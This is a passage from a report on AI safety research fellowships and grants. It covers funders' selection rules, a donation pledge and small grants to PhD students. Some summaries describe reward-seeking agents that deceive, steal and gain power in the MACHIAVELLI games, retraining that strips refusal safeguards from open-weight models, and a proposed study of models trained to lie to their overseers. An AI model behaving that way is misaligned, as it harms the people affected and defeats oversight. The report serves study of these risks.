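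Open Philanthropy also paid half the cost of the five fellows it shared with the institute in 2022: Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Open Philanthropy's announcement mistakenly calls them "postdoctoral" fellows, though it describes each as a current or incoming PhD student. On the same assumptions as before, splitting the cost would reduce the institute's share for all 17 fellows to about $3.6 million.

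Five students held a single fellowship under both funders' names, so the two schemes together supported 53 people (41 plus 17, minus the five counted twice). Almost half of Open Philanthropy's last class also met the Future of Life Institute's stricter criteria, which shows how much broad and strict selection can overlap in practice.

### Four results by fellows

The institute's published list of fellows' results is a poor guide to their work. Eleven of the 15 papers on the list come from Jin's laboratory, and it includes work by only five of the 17 fellows. It omits two of the best-known projects by fellows, a test called MACHIAVELLI and a study of a chess network.

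Stephen Casper, a fellow at MIT, led a survey that does appear on the list, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies, Shi and colleagues, 2023). It covers the method AI companies used to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots. Its 32 authors, who also included Chen and Anwar, reviewed more than 250 papers.

The method has three steps. People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

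P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In the last step, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Casper and his co-authors looked for weaknesses at each step. They separated problems that better engineering could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative evaluators, from fundamental ones, which would remain unless developers changed or supplemented the method. One fundamental problem, which helped motivate Burns's probe, is that people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them. Another is that a single score can't represent people who disagree. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The formula turns that split into a lead of about 0.4 points for A, and training pushes the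 chatbot towards A for everyone.

The survey gave researchers a common list of problems and proposed that companies disclose more about how they collect feedback and check their reward models. It included no new experiments, so it does not show how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does. Its distinction between fixable and fundamental problems also depends on the authors' judgement. For instance, a technique that helps people evaluate difficult work could be seen as a repair to the method or as an addition to it.

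Alexander Pan, a fellow at Berkeley, studied how AI agents pursue goals when bad behaviour can help them succeed. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games by human writers, with more than 570,000 scenes in total. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks one of several actions. It earns points by reaching goals such as winning an election or gaining a fortune.

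To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4 label the scenes for things like deception, physical injury, theft and gains in power, which produced about 2.9 million labels. On a sample that experts also labeled, GPT-4's labels were closer to the experts' than those of paid human annotators. The researchers could then add up an agent's harmful acts over a whole game and compare the total with that of a player choosing at random, which they set at 100.

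They tested two main types of agent. The first learned each game by trial and error, with points as its only reward. The second was a language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, that read the scene and chose an action without training on the game. The trial-and-error agent scored the most points and did more harm than the random player, while the language models scored fewer points and did less harm. Telling a language model to behave morally reduced the harm further but usually lowered its score. The researchers also reduced harm by giving the trial-and-error agent an "artificial conscience", which lowered its estimate of an action's value when a separate model predicted that the action would be immoral.

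The results support the long-standing concern in AI safety that a system trained only to reach a goal will learn harmful shortcuts if they work. But the games are fiction, and their writers decided when to reward lying or violence. An agent that betrays an ally in a story may be following a plot convention. The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents and methods than for predicting how they would behave with real power.

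Erik Jenner, one of the five shared fellows, asked whether a neural network can learn to think ahead without being programmed to. This matters for safety because a system that plans internally could pursue a goal in ways its developers don't see. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible future moves, but the researchers studied the network alone, which processes a position once and suggests a move. The network could do this well by recognising familiar patterns or by working out what happens next.

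The researchers chose more than 20,000 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't, so that simple tricks would rarely be enough. In a typical puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player makes a decisive second move. The researchers slightly altered each position so that the original first move no longer worked, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied its internal activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move.

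Copying most squares made little difference. One of the few that mattered was the square where the player's second move would land, even though the network only had to output the first move. The researchers also found a component that carried information from this square back to the square of the first move. Blocking that link made the network much worse at the puzzles, while blocking the component's other links had far less effect. They also trained a small probe to identify the player's second move from the network's activations, and it was right 92% of the time.

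The three tests are strong evidence that the network takes future moves into account, because in two of them, changing its internal workings altered its choice. However, the puzzles each have one clear best line, and the main tests went only as far as the player's next move. They don't show that the network compares many alternatives, as a search program does. A chess network is also much simpler to study than a language model. Before winning the award, Jenner had worked on understanding the reward models described above, so the chess paper continued his interest in how networks work internally.

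Casper also co-led a more recent study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025), on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with a copy can often undo this with a little extra training. The researchers instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They searched the training data for documents containing terms linked to biological weapons, then removed those that a classifier flagged as dangerous. This filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the filtered data and some on the full set.

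The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed about as well as the others on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it directly into the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might regain what its developers had removed.

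These papers had between six and 32 authors, working with several universities and funders, so they are as hard to credit to a fellowship as the results of Open Philanthropy's fellows. They show that the institute's definition allowed very different methods, from reviewing literature to training new models. Casper's 2025 paper also had partners outside his university who could supply large amounts of computing, which a $10,000 research allowance would not have covered.

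### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

Some fellows will want to work for AI companies after their degrees, since the companies employ many safety researchers and pay them far more than universities do. But anyone who accepts a technical PhD or postdoctoral fellowship must now acknowledge the institute's view that moving to certain companies, "even on a safety team", is "a net negative for humanity".

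A fellow who takes a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship agrees to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonus or stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept. This condition applies to companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The page for its US–China fellowship does not mention the condition.

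The institute most likely introduced the pledge after the fellowships began, between the 2024 round and the one that closed in November 2025. The pledge was in place for the later round. The call for the 2024 class quotes the institute's rules at length and doesn't mention the pledge, although it may have omitted an existing one. The institute hasn't said that the pledge applies to fellows who accepted their awards before it was introduced.

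A fellow who finishes in May and joins OpenAI in September, earning $280,000 a year in salary and $120,000 a year in stock, would owe half of that $400,000 gross pay to charity. The donation would be about $16,700 a month, or $200,000 a year, which equals the total stipend from a five-year PhD fellowship.

How much the fellow keeps depends heavily on tax. If the donation brought no tax relief and the tax bill were 35% of gross pay, the fellow would keep $60,000. With full relief and a 25% tax rate on the other half, the fellow would keep $150,000. Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares when they receive them, so a fellow paid partly in stock might have to hand over shares or make up the value from salary.

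The wording also leaves the length of the commitment unclear. Taking a job within the two years triggers the donations, but the pledge gives no end date for them. Read literally, it would require a fellow who joined after 23 months to give away half their pay for as long as they stayed, but would require nothing from one who joined after 25 months. The institute may have meant the donations to stop at the two-year mark.

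The institute's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes for a job at Anthropic or OpenAI may avoid criticising the company or choose a thesis topic that its managers like. Halving the expected pay weakens that temptation during the PhD, when the fellowship is supposed to keep the student independent. The pledge also protects the institute from paying to train staff for companies it believes are making the world more dangerous. It does not ban fellows from taking these jobs.

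People in the field disagree about whether a safety researcher at a leading company does more good than harm. Those who favour such jobs point out that the companies have the most capable models, the most computing power and control over how the models are released. A researcher there may be able to find a dangerous flaw before the public is exposed to it. Those who agree with the institute reply that safety teams make their employers look responsible and help them build products they can sell, which speeds up the AI race. Open Philanthropy left this judgement to its fellows.

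Another objection is that the pledge reduces one conflict of interest but creates a new one. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it also decides which companies are pushing for regulation strongly enough. Fellows who disagree with its politics must still say that they are aware of its assessment, though not that they share it, and they may later need its approval for their choice of charity. A student who depends on the money may be reluctant to dispute the assessment in public.

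The pledge could also discourage strong applicants. Students offered ordinary university funding can accept that instead and keep all their career options, so the fellowship is least attractive to those with the best alternatives. The institute may see this as a useful filter, because the remaining applicants are more likely to want careers in universities, charities or government. Outsiders can't tell how many people the pledge put off without application numbers from before and after the change.

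The pledge is easiest to justify for jobs that build more capable systems, because that work goes directly against the purpose of the award. It is harder to justify for safety teams, where the institute imposes the same cost on the basis of a contested judgement. The pledge also does not entirely remove the financial incentive to take these jobs. In the more favourable tax case above, the fellow would still take home nearly twice the $80,000 that the institute pays a postdoctoral fellow before tax. There is no record yet of how the pledge works in practice, and there may not be one for years, since a student who started a five-year PhD in 2025 would not normally finish before 2030.

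### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute has paused applications for all three fellowships, saying it wants to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future". It has not linked the decision to the pledge, the small classes or a shortage of money, and it has not announced a new direction.

The notice concerns new applications, so current fellows should keep their funding. A 2026 fellow who starts this autumn could receive it until 2031. Students hoping to start a PhD in autumn 2027 can no longer apply before they start. If the institute reopened applications on its usual schedule in late 2027, its next incoming students would start in 2028.

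## Should a safety fellowship fund only safety research?

The Future of Life Institute currently requires an applicant's planned research to meet its written definition of AI existential safety research. Open Philanthropy let fellows choose their own topics. The selection rule largely determines how much of a fellowship's budget pays for safety research. The Future of Life Institute could change its rule when it reassesses its fellowships.

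### What the institute counts as safety research

The institute's definition has two branches, and their wording has hardly changed since *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021). The first covers research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which kinds of research would make one less likely. A student could list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that an existing list is misguided. A student could also define a property that makes an AI system much more or less dangerous and find a way to measure it.

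The second branch covers technical research that could, if it succeeded, help bring the existential risk from AI down "to extremely low levels". The Future of Life Institute gives five kinds of example:

- interpretability and verification of machine learning systems
- giving AI systems objectives that don't encourage them to deceive their overseers or amass resources
- mathematical frameworks for analysing advanced AI
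- protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks
- solving problems that first-branch research has identified, or building benchmarks for them

Topics on this list don't always qualify. Interpretability counts only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in situations unlike those it has encountered. A similar condition applies to mathematical frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) also names two kinds of work that do not automatically count. One is preventing smaller disasters, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. The other is making AI systems more competent in general, such as by improving models that generate images or text. Either can still qualify if the student has a coherent plan to extend the work and use it to minimize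 existential risk. The institute has since described the first kind as valuable but outside the fellowship's scope, and has not described the second as valuable.

Open Philanthropy also published a list of topics, but only as advice. Its examples were reward learning (teaching a system what people want when nobody can write the goal down), reliability and interpretability. It encouraged applications on topics it hadn't listed and expected fellows to find their own promising directions.

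### Three invented proposals

A fellowship might have three applicants with equally good records. The first wants to make image classifiers robust to attack, the second wants to detect deception in language models, and the third wants to make automated lending fair.

All three could have won an Open Philanthropy fellowship, where their topics would have mattered mainly as evidence of their interest in AI's long-term effects. The funder chose students who worked on similar problems. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) includes Maksym Andriushchenko, who studied robustness to attack. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) includes Julius Adebayo, who worked on constraints including bias and fairness, and Lydia Liu, who studied how algorithms affect different groups over time.

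| Proposal | Open Philanthropy fellows with similar interests | Result under the institute's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Robust image classifiers | Andrew Ilyas (2019), Maksym Andriushchenko (2022) | Depends on the plan |
| Detecting deception in language models | Collin Burns (2021) | Passes if the detector should work in unfamiliar situations |
| Fairness in lending | Julius Adebayo and Lydia Liu (2019) | Fails unless the project changes |

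An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The first student plans to find the most damaging change to each training image and then train the classifier on the altered image. In symbols, the student looks for the parameters θ that minimize

average of [ max over |δ| ≤ 8 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

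where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change to its pixels and L the size of the classifier's error.

As described, the project would probably fail the institute's test. It might stop a car from misreading a road sign, but the institute excludes smaller disasters like that. The project could pass if the student used images as an easy place to develop the method, then spent the later years of the PhD applying it to networks that monitor AI agents for dangerous actions. The plan should also include a way to test whether the protection carries over to those networks, not just a closing paragraph about the importance of robust AI.

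The second student trains language models to lie in certain circumstances, so that it is clear which answers are lies. The student then builds a detector that reads the models' internal activations and tests it on kinds of lies it was not trained on. This fits the definition well, since the institute lists deceiving human overseers as a dangerous behaviour. The test on new kinds of lies matters because of the condition on interpretability. A detector that only catches a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy would fit the definition much less well. Open Philanthropy would not have funded a student with a poor record or no interest in AI's long-term effects, even if the topic was good.

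The third student wants a lending model to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from every group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

As written, this project would fail because it is too close to the institute's example of discrimination in predicting reoffending. The student could propose to study how automated decisions drift from their designers' intentions over many years, using lending as a test case, and then apply the findings to much more powerful systems. But that would be a different thesis, and it might have little to do with equal approval rates.

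### An argument about funding in 2019

In 2019 an anonymous writer proposed in an online discussion that funders offer up to three new scholarships a year to PhD students working on AI safety. Funders already supported several small groups of early-career researchers, including Open Philanthropy's fellows, doctoral scholars at Oxford and a few independent researchers. The writer argued that safety-minded PhD students were, on average, nearly as strong as these groups, so anyone who thought the existing awards were worthwhile should support the new ones too.

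The writer expected the objection that students without funding would be the weaker ones, and suggested limiting the scholarships to students admitted to a top-ten university. The writer also argued that reading about 100 applications would take little time compared with five years of research by three students. Some funders might prefer to pay professors and let them choose students, but the writer thought an interested student was one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new topic.

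Catherine, the Open Philanthropy staff member, replied to this proposal that most of the funder's fellows were not early-career safety researchers. She did not set out the full case for the fellowship, but her correction removed one of the writer's main comparisons, because the fellows' quality was weak evidence about safety-minded students if most fellows belonged to a different group. Only one of the 15 fellows in the first two classes worked mainly on alignment, which fits her description.

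She also objected to the reasoning about averages. A large group can be much weaker than a strong small group within it. If ten students in a pool of 200 are outstanding, we still know very little about the other 190.

The writer accepted that Open Philanthropy's fellowship needed a different justification and set it aside. The writer still argued that safety students at universities such as Toronto and the Australian National University were comparable to the other groups that funders supported. That may have been true, but it rested on the writer's impression of the students. It also mixed up two justifications, since exceptional fellows can make a broad fellowship worthwhile, but a strict one needs evidence that it leads to more safety research.

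### The case for choosing people

The main argument for broad selection is that it lets a fellowship choose the most talented students. A few researchers often produce a large share of a field's important results, and a 22-year-old's record may predict their next five years of work better than their research plan does. Funding only safety research also excludes excellent students who might become interested in safety later.

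Eleven of Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows worked mainly on alignment when it chose them. If only alignment counted as safety research and nobody changed topic, these broadly selected fellows would have to be, on average, 3.7 times as productive as fellows chosen only for safety research to produce the same amount of it per fellow. Counting robustness, interpretability and safe reinforcement learning as well raises the number of safety researchers to 22 and lowers the ratio to 1.9.

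Other AI research may also help safety a little. A grant evaluator guessed in a separate online discussion that targeted safety research was about ten times as effective as research only incidentally related to it. Giving the remaining fellows a tenth of the credit reduces the two ratios to 2.9 and 1.7.

One exceptional fellow could easily be several times as productive as another good researcher, but a whole class of fellows probably couldn't average that. The overlap between the two funders' choices in 2022 suggests that strict selection need not lower the standard much. A volunteer who reviewed applications for the institute's PhD fellowship also found most of them outstanding, though they came mainly from a handful of universities. The calculation leaves out fellows who moved into safety after their award, and the case for broad selection depends heavily on them.

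Another argument for broad awards is that they can persuade mainstream researchers to take safety seriously. A participant in the 2019 discussion suspected that Open Philanthropy was mostly trying to buy prestige for the field. One encouraging case is Andrew Ilyas, who was a first-year student interested in robust and reliable learning systems when he won the fellowship in 2019. He is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon and can supervise students who want to work on safety. He is also listed among the faculty in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, although he might have joined without the fellowship.

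An award's prestige also helps recipients whatever they work on, so a safety funder can advance careers in general AI research. A funder can reach established researchers more directly by paying for projects. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million and invited applications even from people who had barely thought about its topics. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do useful work.

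The third argument is uncertainty about which research matters most, and funders disagree about it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* examines 29 existing directions in AI research for their possible benefits to existential safety. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, named eight as favourites and set a high bar for three. One of those three was conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, which is close to the first branch of the institute's definition. Open Philanthropy said its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and did not identify the objectively most important ones.

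This is a good reason for a funder to consider different methods, but a weaker reason to fund work with no safety purpose. The institute's definition already allows different methods because it is mostly about what the research is for. It predates ChatGPT and still covers work on today's language models.

The application process is less flexible, because the institute asks applicants for the technical details of their proposed research. A critic of academic safety funding has argued online that the field most needs ideas nobody can yet describe in a technical plan. Broad selection suits a student with an unusual question and no clear method, as long as the funder can recognize ability without a plan.

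### The case for choosing plans

Over five years, a student may drift away from safety because the advisor prefers another problem or because a fashionable topic is easier to publish. A funder that chooses plans can hope to reduce this drift, since an agreed plan gives the student a reason to resist. But the institute's light supervision would make a gradual change hard to spot. Some drift is also good for research. A student who started in 2021 and refused to change plans after ChatGPT appeared might have missed the most useful work. Either rule might still fail to keep fellows in the field, since a student can finish a safety thesis and then leave.

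Strict selection should also reduce how much safety money pays for general AI progress. Sixteen of Open Philanthropy's fellows worked mainly on general capability, theory or other AI topics. At the average cost of $212,000 each, their fellowships came to about $3.4 million. The institute would reject Aidan Gomez's work on scaling, for example, unless it belonged to a safety plan.

The harm from such awards is probably small, because companies spend far more on the same research. Students this strong would also have found other funding, so the award may have had little effect on how fast AI advanced. But if the fellowship didn't change what these students did, it didn't do much for safety either.

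Research on a safety topic can still advance capabilities. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, the pseudonymous critic defun (2024) complained that Open Philanthropy had funded professors who were building AI agents. The grants were for benchmarks to measure what agents could do, including $1,045,620 to Princeton University for one on software engineering. Such a benchmark can warn the public about dangerous abilities, but developers can also use it to improve their products. The institute's definition allows benchmarks too. Strict selection can exclude projects whose main aim is to make AI more capable, but it is less effective at preventing safety research from doing so as a side effect.

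Strict selection also makes a funder easier to hold accountable, because outsiders can compare a fellow's papers with a published definition. They can't easily check whether an Open Philanthropy applicant was sincerely interested in AI's long-term effects. But the institute's wording leaves plenty of room for judgement, because almost any technical project "could" reduce risk if it went well enough, while very few would reduce it to extremely low levels. The institute doesn't publish fellows' research plans or explain its choices, so outsiders can't tell how it decides such cases. A funder that chooses people can instead be accountable by publishing what its fellows went on to do.

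### Do strict rules encourage relabelling?

Strict rules give applicants a reason to describe ordinary machine learning as safety research. Professors have a reason to go along with it, because they don't have to pay a fellow from their grants. The Future of Life Institute has invited professors interested in "free funding for grad students or postdocs" to join its research community.

The exception for work that belongs to a coherent plan makes relabelling easier, because the institute then has to tell a serious plan from a well-written excuse. But without the exception, the institute would have to reject the image-classifier project even if the student had a serious plan to use the method on dangerous systems. The institute could check a plan by asking what the student would do differently if existential risk were not a concern. If the experiments for all five years would stay the same,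 the student has probably changed only the project's description.

The institute's interviews, references and advisor confirmations make a false description harder to maintain. The critic who objected to technical plans doubted that the confirmations were worth much, because professors are tempted to promise whatever brings in money. The critic knew about a dozen professors in the institute's community at least slightly, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory work. This is one person's impression, and exploratory work is only part of what the definition covers.

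Applicants can also misrepresent their interests under broad selection. Those applying to Open Philanthropy could exaggerate their interest in AI's long-term effects, and they didn't have to commit to a safety project afterwards. Under a strict rule, applicants who relabel other work as safety research at least leave a written plan that the funder can compare with the finished thesis. Neither funder has published such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how common relabelling is.

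### When companies do safety research too

Both funders designed their rules when AI companies did less safety research than they do now. Some companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's began as a six-month programme for 10 to 15 people. According to Anthropic, each fellow now gets about $15,000 a month for computing. The institute's PhD fellows get less than that for a whole year of research. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety.

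In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include ethics and privacy as well as robustness and the oversight of AI agents. The student working on fairness in lending might have a better chance there than with the institute. So what counts as safety depends partly on the funder, and a company's definition can be broader than a charity's.

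As companies do more safety research, projects that meet the institute's definition also become less likely to need charitable money. Of the three invented projects, the one on deception fits the definition best, but it is probably also the one a company would most like to fund, because a developer needs to detect deception in its own models. The institute asks existing PhD students about their other funding, but it does not require applicants to show that the research would not happen otherwise.

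Successful safety research can also become part of an ordinary product. Open Philanthropy listed reward learning among its main examples of alignment research, and developers later used a form of it, learning from human feedback, to turn language models into popular chatbots. Open Philanthropy had pointed out that learning complex goals would let developers apply reinforcement learning to many more tasks. The institute's pledge discourages fellows from joining certain companies, but those companies can still use the fellows' published results for free.

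Companies have little reason to pay for some safety research, such as a study showing that their main safety method can't work, or theory that may have no use for ten years. University researchers are freer to do both, but they often can't examine the most advanced models from the inside. A company fellowship doesn't always solve that problem. OpenAI's fellows receive credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

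A funder could respond by keeping a definition like the institute's and also asking applicants why a company is unlikely to do the same work. This would direct money towards neglected research, but applicants would have to guess what companies are doing in private. The funder would also need an exception for independent checks of companies' results, which are valuable because someone outside the company does them.

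## What do small grants and partial fellowships pay for?

Many PhD students who want to work on AI safety already have a stipend and may need only a few thousand dollars for computing, a term without teaching, or a few months in another laboratory. Until August 2026 they could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals. Coefficient Giving still considers requests to pay for particular degrees, and most fellows in the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship get a research budget but no money for living costs.

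### How the Long-Term Future Fund handled a request

The fund started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which pools donations for causes favoured by effective altruists, people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Its managers could support anything that improved humanity's long-term prospects, but in the last few years they mostly funded work on AI risk. The fund relied on part-time managers whose main work was research, policy or running organisations.

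To apply, a student sent a description of the work and a budget. The fund switched from fixed rounds to rolling applications in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021), though it held a fixed round again in early 2025. Applicants had to show they had the skills for the work. They also needed either a project with a large expected benefit or, if they wanted career support, a strong interest in an area such as AI risk.

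The managers rejected some applications without a full review. Each remaining application went to one manager, who checked the budget and adjusted it where necessary. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. A common rule of thumb was to offer about 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The rule suits independent researchers better than students, who are used to living on much less.

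When fund managers disagreed, they voted. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fund leaned towards paying when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because a project that excited one manager seemed more likely to have a very large effect than one that they all mildly liked. A student with an unusual topic therefore had to convince only one manager, provided nobody else strongly objected.

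The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. Payment could take longer, and several grants in the 2023 payout report were still unpaid when the report was published.

At the time, the fund published each recipient's name, the amount and a short description of the work, but recipients could ask to stay anonymous or to be left out. In the period to April 2023, 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, chose to be left out. Any count of student grants based on public records is therefore a minimum.

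### What students received

The table counts grants whose public descriptions show that the money was for someone's master's degree or PhD. A few grants with vaguer descriptions may also have gone to students.

| Period | PhD grants | Master's grants | Total | Share of money recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 – April 2023 | 16 ($441,275) | 4 ($69,760) | $511,035 | 3.9% |
| May 2023 – March 2024 | 2 ($116,046) | 4 ($191,477) | $307,523 | 4.9% |
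| **Both periods** | **18 ($557,321)** | **8 ($261,237)** | **$818,558** | **4.2%** |

The 18 PhD grants had a median of about $10,700, and the largest was $139,000 over 25 months. Together, the grants cost less than one five-year doctorate at MIT's current rates. Twelve were for AI topics. The others were for subjects such as detecting new pathogens and public attitudes to existential risk, or had no clearly stated topic.

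Some students used the money to supplement their income. Ondrej Bajgar received $11,579 to support two years of an AI safety PhD at Oxford. That is less than $6,000 a year, so he almost certainly had other funding. Josiah Lopez-Wild got $2,500 for a computer in May 2022 and an $8,000 scholarship for his PhD research in January 2023.

Daniel Herrmann's grant was much larger, at $64,000, because it replaced paid work. It freed his time from teaching during a PhD on embedded agency, the study of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. A fellowship would have freed the same hours, but the grant let him get them partway through his degree without changing his topic or university.

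The fund also gave Conor McGlynn $17,220 to build up his knowledge of AI governance before he started a PhD in science and technology policy at Harvard. A grant at this stage may help more than the same sum in the third year, because a student who arrives with a clear research question is in a better position to choose an advisor.

Alan Chan received $12,321 for a four-month visit to work with David Krueger, an AI safety researcher. They planned to test language models for non-myopia, a tendency to pursue outcomes beyond the immediate answer. The grant isn't in the table because its description doesn't mention a degree, but visits like this let students get help with safety research when their own advisors know little about it.

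Grants for computing could be smaller still. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical safety project, which was not part of a degree. He tested whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. People without expert knowledge supplied the training data, and experts checked the results. The models did not reliably follow instructions on the hard tasks, even when they very probably had the knowledge to answer correctly. Clymer published a paper and a benchmark. Few researchers will produce as much with $1,500, but the amount would have been trivial in a fellowship budget and may be hard for a beginner to find.

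The fund also sometimes paid for a whole year of a PhD. Hunar Batra received $66,046 for tuition and living expenses at Oxford, where she planned to build tools to speed up alignment research. Cole Wyeth received $50,000, about two-thirds of it for tuition, for a year at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He was studying AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, under Marcus Hutter, who invented it. Earlier, in 2021, the fund awarded Amon Elders $250,000 for a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021).

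### Was it worth paying people to learn?

Many of the fund's grants paid mainly for learning and only secondarily for research results. The managers gave their fullest explanation for a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi towards tuition for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Some managers doubted his proposed research directions, and some were unsure whether master's degrees were worth funding. They decided the doubts about his research mattered less because the grant was mainly meant to build his skills.

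The fund's managers compared Mukobi with recent graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. The fund often paid these graduates to continue their projects independently. The managers thought Mukobi was better than the median MATS graduate at motivating himself and finding his own direction. They also thought a master's degree was less risky for the student than working alone, since universities offer more social support, and that it would help him get into a PhD programme or a policy job. The main disadvantage was that he might get less guidance on alignment than someone continuing a MATS project.

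Mukobi later reported that the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He published several papers and was admitted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He also graduated a term early, so he didn't need all the money. The outcome is encouraging, but he might have reached a PhD programme without the grant, since he had already founded Stanford's AI alignment group and had a perfect undergraduate record.

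The fund may have been training staff for AI companies, since anyone who learns machine learning to make AI safer can also use it to make AI more capable. When critics in an online discussion asked for an assurance that the fund wouldn't pay for harmful work, the managers who answered said they couldn't give a strong one.

One grant manager argued that the shortage of grants was leading more people to join AI companies. He knew researchers who were applying to teams at Anthropic that make AI more capable, because they wanted a reasonably secure job near safety research and could find little else. He suspected that many of the applicants he had to reject would have been less likely to join such a company if they had received a grant. He also argued that people from the safety community had advanced AI capabilities mostly through work intended to do so, and rarely by accident through safety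 research.

A second manager agreed, but only while money was short. With more money, the fund would support promising beginners as well as researchers whom Anthropic would already hire. Training beginners was more likely to add to the companies' workforce, but he still thought it was good value. PhD students could be in either group. A grant to a fourth-year student may keep a capable researcher in a university, while a grant to learn programming before a degree creates a new candidate for both the companies and academic research.

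Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had hired several independent researchers whom the fund had supported to work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's activations into interpretable features. The researchers continued working on interpretability there. The Future of Life Institute would count such hires as a loss, even if they joined a safety team, while others would count them as a success.

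### Money runs short

The managers approved a grant if they thought it was good enough compared with other uses of the money, so an applicant's chances depended partly on donations. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the supply of money fell. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors to similar causes, collapsed in November 2022, and the fund raised its standard for approving grants at the end of that year. It would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022 under the new standard.

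In July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, roughly enough for a month at its recent rate of spending. The managers put on hold about 40% of the grants that had passed the higher bar. The bar rose again and peaked around September 2023, then returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the 2024 payout report. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications in the first period in the table and 19.3% in the second.

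PhD grants also fell, from an average of one a month to two in eleven months, a steeper drop than in the fund's grants as a whole. This is only weak evidence that managers had become less keen on funding doctorates, because the numbers are small and some grants are missing from the public record. But students with equally good applications faced different odds depending on when they applied.

### What replaced the fund in 2026

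EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), by the fund's outgoing lead, gives several reasons for the closure. Other funders now make large numbers of AI safety grants, and the managers had other projects they considered more valuable. Some of the grants the lead most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, also carried legal complications for the charity that houses EA Funds.

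The fund had about $3.7 million left. Roughly $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other projects that fit its original purpose, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Individuals can apply, and the organisers expect to hold a round about every three months.

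The remaining $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund supports individuals as well as organisations, so a student can apply for money for a new project.

The new fund's priorities make it a less suitable source of tuition, however. In announcing it, EA Funds argued that the field has many ways to find and train people but too few organisations to employ them, and gave a PhD as an example of the "safer options" that people may choose when money for a new project comes too late. Former applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund can still apply for a few thousand dollars for computing, but those who want two years of living costs may do better with Coefficient Giving.

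### Coefficient Giving's money for degrees

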